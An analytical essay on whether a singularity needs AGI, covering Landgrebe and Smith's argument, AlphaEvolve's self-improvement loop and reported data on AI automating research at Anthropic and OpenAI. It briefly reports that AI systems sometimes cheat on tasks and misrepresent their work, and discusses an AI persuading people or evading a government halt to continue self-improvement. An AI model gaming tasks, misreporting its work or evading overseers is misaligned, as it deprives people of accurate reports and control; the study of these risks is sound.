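Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which no advance in physics will ever make possible. The comparison would be fair if AGI broke a law of nature, but they accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a physical system with human intelligence already exists. They still deny that people can engineer another one using a computer, but that claim needs a separate argument.

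Landgrebe and Smith's later reply to Rapaport weakens that argument. They say the limit comes from the foundations of human mathematical skill, which are "almost certainly biological" and let us describe only regular patterns. In the book, they had said that a mathematical impossibility does not come from any shortcoming of human brains, and a biological limit on our mathematics is such a shortcoming. It might make AGI very hard for us to design, but it isn't a mathematical truth like Turing's result.

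So the first half of the argument fails as a proof, but it gives some reason to think that AGI could be harder to achieve than its advocates expect. How strong that reason is depends on how well machines do at the tasks that Landgrebe and Smith thought were out of reach.

### Conversation and language models

The most prominent of these tasks is conversation. A few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Landgrebe and Smith claimed that machines would never master human language. Rapaport reports that they also consider mastering it necessary and sufficient for AGI.

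Their main reason is that no set of past conversations is representative of future ones, so a program has nothing suitable to learn from. Even the right length for a pause depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party. They add that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. This is plausible, since with a thousand possible remarks at each turn, four turns allow a trillion conversations, and the galaxy has a few hundred billion stars.

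But large numbers alone don't prevent a machine from learning. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them, yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that the program AlphaGo plays better than humans. They would say that Go has fixed rules and conversation doesn't. That is a better argument, but it doesn't depend on the number of possibilities.

The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the core argument and a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". According to the publisher's description, it applies the argument to large language models and treats AI systems as pieces of mathematics, which cannot think, feel or will. In a 2024 reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith had already said that ChatGPT changed nothing. They consider it narrow AI because it can respond only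 to prompts that relate to its training material, and because it merely computes the most likely continuation of a text without understanding it.

On this view, fluent conversation doesn't count as mastery of language unless the machine understands what it says. Rapaport partly agrees. He wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gives appropriate responses over a whole conversation, but that it doesn't understand them. Even if no language model understands anything, a system that writes a better training program has improved AI, and an intelligence explosion only needs the improvement.

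The claim that language models are narrow looks weaker now than it did in 2024. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to describe as responding to its training material. Landgrebe and Smith could object that Astra explored by trial and error, which Scheler's definition excludes, but the definition would then exclude human play as well, because humans also have to explore these games.

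### Fjelland's objection to the reassurance

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that machines won't acquire general intelligence. He accepts that machines can't master conversation, because even a simple one depends on the whole situation, and that nobody can emulate a brain when nobody can model even the most primitive single-celled organism. But *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (Fjelland, 2024) rejects the conclusion that we have nothing to fear. Fjelland doubts that ruling the world takes general intelligence, and cites the politicians of the last decade as his reason.

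He doesn't expect machines to literally govern anyone. He worries about propaganda, surveillance and the loss of fulfilling jobs, and most of all about people losing the skills they leave to machines. One of his examples is the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, which was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in 1995 when its satellite navigation antenna came out of position. The ship drifted off course for thirty hours without the crew noticing. An officer failed to see a buoy he should have passed but didn't report it because he trusted the equipment, and the ship ran onto a sandbank.

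Landgrebe and Smith grant that drivers are losing the ability to read maps, but they say their book is about whether people can create intelligence, not whether technology is good for society. They add that most people exchange one set of habits for another. They are also confident that new occupations will replace the old ones.

Leaving out the social effects of technology is reasonable for a book, but less so for one that promises AI "without fear". Fjelland suggests changing the title and removing the subtitle and the last page. His position is consistent because none of the harms he lists requires AGI. So someone can accept all of steps A1 to C and still reject the reassurance claim.

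### Whether a singularity needs AGI

The second half of the argument is shorter:

- D1. A singularity would require an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself.
- D2. At least in the early stages, this AI would need help from people, and would therefore have to communicate with them persuasively, to achieve a series of highly complex goals.
- D3. Only an AGI could achieve such goals.
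- D4. So a singularity would require an AGI.
- E. Since AGI is impossible, so is a singularity.

Rapaport thinks that E follows trivially from C, because he takes the singularity to be the point at which an AGI becomes more intelligent than humans. But Landgrebe and Smith describe it as the point after which the development of AI becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. On that definition, D2 and D3 are needed to show that the singularity requires AGI.

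D1 resembles the third step of Good's argument, and both concern a single ability, engineering better machines. But under D2 people would help, so the AI would not need the whole ability itself. An explosion depends on whether people and machines together can build better machines, and whether the machines' share of the work grows.

### Whether the AI has to persuade anyone

According to D2, a machine would have to persuade people because it would need their help. This makes sense if the machine has a plan that people don't share. To build a factory for its own purposes, for example, it would have to win over the landowners, the parts suppliers and the people who could switch it off.

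The people who build AI, however, already want better AI and are willing to pay for it. Anthropic doesn't need Claude to persuade it to train a successor. Much of the help also goes from the model to researchers, who ask it for code or ideas and keep what works. AI companies do have to persuade investors, suppliers and governments, but their managers can do that.

Persuasion would matter if people turned against the work. If a government ordered a halt, the loop would stop unless someone changed the government's mind or evaded the order. So an explosion depends on human cooperation for as long as people control the money, chips and electricity. But companies can cooperate for their own reasons, without the AI having to persuade them.

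Influencing people may not require general intelligence either. Fjelland recalls ELIZA, an early conversation program by Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Weizenbaum knew that the program understood nothing, and he was surprised that users believed it understood them. Convincing people of this is much easier than convincing them to build a chip factory, so ELIZA is only weak evidence against D2. But Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on persuasion requiring mastery of language, and ELIZA produced a strong belief in its users without that mastery.

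### Whether only an AGI could design a better AI

D3 is the more important premise, because an explosion requires designing better AI. If "achieve" means doing all the work alone, D3 may be true, but then no human can achieve such goals either. Nobody can personally design a chip, manufacture it, build the data centre and train the model. Thousands of specialists do this together, and a machine that did some of their work much faster could speed up the whole project even if it couldn't do the rest.

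In their reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith concede that humans and machines working together could produce new kinds of machines. They say this is already happening with successive versions of language models, but that humans are doing the engineering. This was a fair description of most AI research when they wrote it, but it doesn't establish D3, because machines can take over more and more of the engineering without becoming AGIs.

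The AI also would not have to look after young children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty reply, two things that Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can build a machine to do.

They also accept that narrow AI can outperform humans in confined settings with fixed rules, such as Go. Some parts of AI research are like this, because a computer can check whether a new program gives the right answer and how long it takes. A system that tries a million variants and keeps the fastest isn't intelligent by Scheler's definition, which excludes trial and error, but the way a program was found doesn't affect how fast it runs.

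Landgrebe and Smith could defend a narrower version of D3, that research itself demands open-ended judgement. Someone has to decide which problem is worth solving, choose the measure of success and notice when the measure has become misleading. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar point about AlphaGo. Its engineers gave it carefully prepared examples of play, and the program couldn't have found such material by itself.

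Landgrebe and Smith also discuss the computer scientist Erik Larson, who thinks that human intelligence depends on abduction, the ability to guess at a good explanation. For instance, a researcher who gets a strange result from a training run has to guess whether the cause is a bug, bad data or a real discovery before testing anything. Landgrebe and Smith say every attempt to engineer this kind of inference has failed.

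Their argument about conversation applies to research as well. Each discovery changes which experiments are worth trying next, so past research isn't a representative sample of future research. A system trained on machine translation papers from 2005 would learn little about how to improve a language model today. Landgrebe and Smith see the same weakness in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It does very well on proteins that resemble known ones and worse on families with no known structure. If AI research systems share this weakness, they will be least useful when progress depends on a new approach.

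This defence of D3 is much more plausible than the original, and it doesn't rely on any theorem about complex systems. But it supports a weaker claim than D4. People can supply the judgement while machines speed up the rest, until the human share of the work becomes the bottleneck. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, this is already happening.

For growth to continue beyond that limit, machines would need research judgement of their own, and it is unclear whether they could have it without being AGIs. Many scientists have excellent judgement in their own field and are no wiser than anyone else outside it, which suggests that the ability can be quite specialized. But they all have ordinary human intelligence too, and nobody knows how much their judgement depends on it. Engineers can more easily find out how far a machine can get with a problem and a measure of success chosen by people,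 because they can build such a system and see whether it improves AI.

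## AlphaEvolve: a program search that speeds up AI training

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better computer programs. One of the programs it has improved helps train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. This makes AlphaEvolve a small working example of recursive self-improvement.

### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a division of labour in which a person defines what to improve and the system works out how:

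1. A person supplies a program that already works, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs any candidate and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt, together with its score and some other programs as inspiration.
3. A Gemini model proposes a change, usually as a list of lines to find and lines to replace them with.
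4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it. Easy tests can come first, so that bad candidates drop out cheaply.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the next round starts from there.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also preserves some variety, because the best program so far may not lead to better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator determining which ones survive.

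Language models make many mistakes, but they do little harm in AlphaEvolve because the evaluator discards bad proposals. If nine proposals out of ten are useless and the tenth runs faster, the evaluator keeps only the tenth.

The program that helps train Gemini is a kernel, a small piece of code that performs one basic operation on a chip. This one multiplies matrices, or tables of numbers. Large tables don't fit into a chip's fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. If the tiles are too small, the chip wastes time fetching data, and if they are too big, they don't fit into the memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the tables and on details of the chip, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it.

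AlphaEvolve rewrote that rule, and the evaluator timed each version on Google's own AI chips, using half of a collection of table shapes from real work. The researchers kept the other half to check that the winning rule also worked on shapes not used in the search. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the system received no information about the hardware other than the running times.

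### What Google gained

The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The second figure is smaller because the kernel is only one part of training. A program that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so if this saved 1 per cent of the total, the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time. Even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only that 5 per cent. This is a small example of the bottleneck described in Thorstad's third objection.

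The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning the kernel used to take several months of dedicated work and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks. Either way, engineers can move on to other problems much sooner.

An early version of AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to the machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of processor time but still has free memory can't take another job, so the memory goes to waste. The new rule is short enough to work through by hand. Let *a* be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would use, and *b* the share of its free memory. The rule gives each machine a penalty of

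*a* + *b* + *a*/*b* + *b*/*a*

and prefers the machine with the lowest. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the penalty is 3. On one with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.5 and 0.1 and the penalty is 5.8. The job goes to the first machine, which avoids leaving 72 gigabytes on the second with only two processors to use them.

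This rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide, equivalent to 7,000 extra machines in a fleet of a million. Google also uses its data centres for search, email and video, so only some of the gain goes back into AI.

Other results were less impressive than they sound. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, but other design software later caught the same flaw independently. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel, a core component of language models, by 32 per cent. The speedup applied to one model in use on graphics chips, so it made answers faster but not training.

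### Results since 2025

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next generation of AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a chip's or computer's fast temporary storage, a task that had previously taken people months. The company also credits it with advances in the building blocks of neural networks and in generating artificial training data. These advances could make models better as well as cheaper, but the company doesn't quantify them or give a newer figure for Gemini's training time.

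Google DeepMind also reports that customers have used AlphaEvolve to speed up training by much more. Schrödinger, a company that simulates molecules for drug research, sped up training roughly fourfold for its models of the forces between atoms. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, after a three-week search that tried nearly 6,000 programs (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The customers probably gained more because their engineers had left much more room for improvement in their training code than Google's engineers had in Gemini's. AlphaEvolve doesn't run on the customers' models, so these gains don't help improve the next version of AlphaEvolve.

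Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches for faster kernels in a similar way to AlphaEvolve. It made some of Meta's production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours. Nearly all these figures come from companies reporting on their own products, and Google has a commercial reason to advertise AlphaEvolve. The 1 per cent figure is more believable than most because it is modest.

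### Five rounds of improvement

Suppose that training a model costs $100 million, and that each generation of AI finds a way to make the next one 1 per cent cheaper to train. The second model costs $99 million, the third $98.01 million, and after five rounds the cost is 0.99⁵ × $100 million, or about $95.1 million. Larger gains compound very differently:

| Saving in each round | Cost after five rounds | Rounds needed to halve the cost |
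|---|---|---|
| 1% | $95.1 million | 69 |
| 5% | $77.4 million | 14 |
| 13% | $49.8 million | 5 |
| 50% | $3.1 million | 1 |

At two rounds a year, halving the cost by steps of 1 per cent would take more than 34 years.

Whether a gain matters also depends on how fast AI is improving without it. If researchers were already halving the cost of training a model of a given quality every year, a 1 per cent cut would be worth about five days of their progress, and a 13 per cent cut more than ten weeks. With two rounds a year, cuts of 13 per cent would speed up progress substantially.

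Saving the same percentage each round would not be an explosion, however large the percentage, because progress accelerates only if the savings grow or the rounds get shorter. If the savings doubled each time, from 1 per cent to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the cost after five rounds would be $72 million and falling faster each round. If they halved each time, the total saving would never reach 2 per cent.

The second pattern is more likely for a single kernel. Once AlphaEvolve has found a good tiling rule, another search on the same chip will probably find a smaller improvement. New chips need new rules, but these may only maintain the efficiency reached on the old chips.

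The best reply to this is that training has many parts. If AlphaEvolve found ten separate savings of 1 per cent in every round, the cost would fall by almost 10 per cent each round and by about 40 per cent over five. Novikov and colleagues expect their results to encourage people to write evaluators for more problems. They also suggest training the next Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that the models could produce better solutions without such a long search. This would improve the models directly and would probably improve AlphaEvolve too. It could plausibly lead to bigger gains, but the published savings don't show that the gains are growing from one generation to the next.

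### Whether AlphaEvolve is narrow

AlphaEvolve had a precursor, AlphaTensor, that was narrow by any definition, because it could only look for ways of multiplying matrices with fewer steps. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned this search into a single-player game and trained AlphaTensor by having it play.

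The usual method of multiplying two tables of four rows and four columns takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, but it works only in an arithmetic whose sole numbers are 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve later found one with 48 that also works for ordinary numbers. (The faster Gemini kernel doesn't use it, since the tiling rule changes only how the work is divided.)

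The philosopher Toby Ord counts AlphaTensor as a minor example of AI automating part of AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where humans do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Under that definition, a program that can't process language can still take part in recursive self-improvement.

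AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because it works on any problem whose solution can be written as code and scored automatically. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Companies have since used it to plan warehouse routes, forecast demand and correct errors in DNA sequencing.

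But AlphaEvolve can't do much without an evaluator. It would be little use for deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing, because nobody can write a program that reliably scores that. Novikov and colleagues also exclude tasks that need manual experiments. Even in mathematics, choosing the right score can take most of the effort. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This supports the narrower version of Landgrebe and Smith's premise, that research needs open-ended judgement, since so far people have supplied most of that judgement.

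Gemini, the language model inside AlphaEvolve, is much broader than the tool. It can discuss history or draft a letter, and its wide knowledge of programming and mathematics lets it propose sensible changes. An earlier system, FunSearch, used small models trained only on code. It needed millions of attempts where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and it could change only 10 to 20 lines at a time. When Novikov and colleagues restricted AlphaEvolve to a single small model, its results also got worse. So a defender of the dependence claim can fairly say that more capable, more general models make the loop work better. However, the comparisons don't separate the effect of breadth from that of size, and they don't show that the loop needs a general model.

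The defender could go further and call Gemini an AGI, as Agüera y Arcas's lenient definition would allow. Then AlphaEvolve would no longer be an example of self-improvement without AGI. But the original system used versions of Gemini from early 2025, so AGI would have existed by then, and the third step of the common reply, that there is no AGI, would be false. Anyone who keeps that step has to accept that a system without AGI has improved the training of its own successor.

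### A loop that exists and a loop that sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, two things that people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow, which is true of most technologies. Self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer. It requires that AI can speed up AI progress even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and the other outside inputs stop growing. Similarly, a microphone and a loudspeaker in the same room form a feedback loop at any volume, but they start to howl only if the sound returns to the microphone louder than before.

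AlphaEvolve is a feedback loop. To show that the loop is self-sustaining, Google would have to hold its staff and chips constant and still see progress accelerate. A 1 per cent cut in training time is far too small to show this. It lets Google train a very slightly better Gemini for the same money, but that model may not find another 1 per cent cut. The growth model below gives the exact condition for a self-sustaining loop.

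The time each round takes is a further obstacle. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months. If training takes 90 days of that time, a 1 per cent cut brings the next model forward by less than a day. If AI systems keep shortening their own training, Ord expects the training time to reach a minimum.

Some loops are much faster. AlphaEvolve already has one, in which Gemini can generate better instructions for its own prompts during a search. Novikov and colleagues found that this improved the results. But Ord thinks a system that only redesigns the software around an unchanged model would soon run out of improvements. To go further, it would have to change the model, which would again take months of training.

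AlphaEvolve therefore shows that AI can help to improve itself before it is an AGI. An intelligence explosion may still need AGI, because AlphaEvolve's known gains are far too small to cause one. A much larger effect would probably require AI to take over some of the work that AlphaEvolve leaves to people, such as choosing the problems and deciding what counts as success.

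## AI systems doing AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now use AI for a wider range of research tasks than AlphaEvolve can do. Their language models write code, run experiments and sometimes propose new ones. People disagree about whether any of these models is an AGI, so the companies' experience is the best available test of whether AI can do the work an intelligence explosion requires before there is agreement that AGI exists.

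Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which sell the models they measure. Impressive figures may attract customers and investors, but they may also attract regulators.

### Code and productivity at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company counts the lines that reach production and can be traced to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share a little, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest.

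The share of code lines that Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work. An engineer might spend a morning finding out why a model learns badly and then change only one line of code, while Claude might write five hundred lines of routine tests in the same time. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

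In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for drawing conclusions from a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

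It is also unclear how much a company speeds up when its staff become more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the fourfold one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Its author guesses that a fivefold speedup of researchers' work would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace, which is a reason either to expect very fast progress or to doubt that the gain was fourfold.

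### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's newer measure covers research as well as code. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale's levels. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use without human involvement.

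Suppose a training run keeps crashing. At level 3, a researcher tells Claude which logs to read and which settings to try. At level 4, she asks it to find and fix the fault, then approves the repair. At level 5, Claude would notice and repair the crash itself, and the researcher might never hear about it.

In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, and none of the work was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* starts the rise at 1 per cent in March, while Mint starts it at less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are compatible with the monthly series on the website Globaia, which lists 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 per cent for March to August.

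To produce these figures, Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task and used Claude to rate how much of each one Claude did, based on Slack messages and other internal records. When Anthropic checked these ratings against those of its staff, they matched exactly 59 per cent of the time and were within one level 97 per cent of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time. So Claude doesn't seem to be a worse judge than the staff, but the levels are vague, and an error of one level is enough to confuse collaborating with leading.

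The 26 per cent also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the tasks that Claude leads once took up 26 per cent of researchers' time and now take none, and everything else goes at the old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Any larger speedup has to come from tasks on which people and AI work together. These make up most of the rest, since more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above.

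### How good Claude is at research

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the comparison with the human and with older models matters more than the number 52. As with AlphaEvolve, the goal and scoring method are fixed, so the result is evidence that the models can carry out research well, but not that they can choose what to research.

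In an April 2026 project that left more of the work to AI, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor got 60 per cent of questions right and the strong model got 80 per cent, a method that reached 70 per cent would have closed half of the gap.

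Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, equivalent to a score of just under 65 in this example. The agents recovered 97 per cent, equivalent to a score above 79, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

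Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

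This was an easy test, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the human's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If good and bad human choices were equally common, a model that won 64 per cent of the time against bad choices and 20 per cent against good ones would win 42 per cent overall, so the human would still be the better guide more often than not. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64 per cent, because all the models faced the same 129 moments.

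Anthropic concludes that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about goals. The company calls the missing ability "research taste", which includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. For example, the system might repeat an experiment with ten different settings and write up the results after a person has decided that the experiment is worth doing.

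The intern also needs a good deal of help. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. A success in OpenAI's figures can therefore include human help, which is one reason the figures don't measure what the system can do alone.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. It also reports that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. One of the paper's authors, Jakub Pachocki, is OpenAI's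 chief scientist, and two others work at Anthropic, so these admissions are more believable than the companies' claims of success.

### Evidence against rapid automation

A direct way to test AI as a researcher is to give it a real research question and ask experts who worked on that question to judge the answer. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using questions from two unpublished papers so the agents couldn't have learned the answers from the internet. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results.

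Two cases are very few, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question. Still, they are better evidence about complete research than the share of code that Claude writes, because someone who knew the subject had to accept or reject the finished work. Chan, Winter and colleagues, however, mention an automated system that generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops usually accept less finished work than the conferences that host them, so this success is easy to reconcile with the two cases.

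The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a different objection in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's own data on real research tasks as showing that newer models, though better on public tests, aren't much better at the work its researchers need done. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lends this reading some support by pointing out that test scores may not reflect how much work AI automates in practice. But Naam's argument concerns only OpenAI's tasks, so it doesn't rule out a speedup at another company.

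Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on abilities and risks published with the model in September, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress due to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the same card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. A speedup of that size can fall short of doubling, so the card is good evidence against the most dramatic claims but poor evidence that AI makes no difference.

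### METR's inspection of Anthropic

The most important outside check is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

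METR fitted a trend to the models' scores on an index that combines many tests. The scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

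This contradicts the Opus 5.5 system card less than it seems to. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters calculate 1.7. METR also had newer models to study, which it gives as the main reason its estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5.

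There are several reasons to doubt the doubling. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were a factor of 1.3 or 3. When it added other companies' models to the trend, its estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic had been behind in 2025 and was partly catching up, or that the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. The tests also cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

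Staff now report larger gains than in March. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the company's redactions make METR's report harder to verify. But he argues, in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster too. His concern is reasonable, but also convenient for a company that was about to go public.

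The speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. If METR is even roughly right, AI can speed up AI research considerably without replacing the researchers, and without anyone having settled whether it is an AGI. This matters a great deal for the claim that the singularity depends on AGI. METR's data don't show whether the speedup was a single jump or the beginning of a loop that keeps accelerating.

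### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 people, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with systems that could do so, and what the risks were.

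Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects without people. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

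Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would take new breakthroughs. People at the companies said they had watched one sceptical prediction after another fail. Sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. One doctoral student said that an academic who brings up an intelligence explosion risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

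These reasons are more useful than the study's percentages. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. Most people they invited didn't take part. People who have thought about an intelligence explosion are probably more likely than other researchers to consider it important, so we can't infer much about the profession as a whole from the figure of 20 out of 25. The interviews also took place before most of the progress that Anthropic has measured.

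Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. The more common prediction already looks right, because much of the speedup that METR measured at Anthropic came from models the company had not released.

### Whether the missing abilities amount to generality

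In 15 of the interviews, researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Epoch AI made a similar distinction in June 2026 when it rated 62 tasks that researchers and engineers do at leading AI companies. According to Globaia's summary of the ratings, AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still decide what to work on, what to release and how to divide the computing power, and AI only helps them think. Epoch calls the ratings best guesses.

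Current systems have most of the skills needed to carry out research, although they are unreliable on long tasks. They can design experiments when given a goal and a way to score the results. They are much weaker at choosing the goal and at recognizing when the score has become misleading or finished work isn't good enough.

Two of the people Field and colleagues interviewed thought the difficulty was in judging ideas rather than having them. A model can produce a thousand proposals overnight, but if each one takes a day to test on expensive chips, the company needs somebody who can pick the ten worth testing.

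It would be odd to call research taste generality, because most people don't have it. A machine could match the average person at nearly every intellectual task and still have poor research taste. Good taste may also be confined to one field, like much scientific judgement. One interviewee at a leading company thought that a model that is very good at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research and needs only a little more work to get there. Chan, Winter and colleagues likewise think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it happens on computers, often has clear measures of success and is the work AI companies know best.

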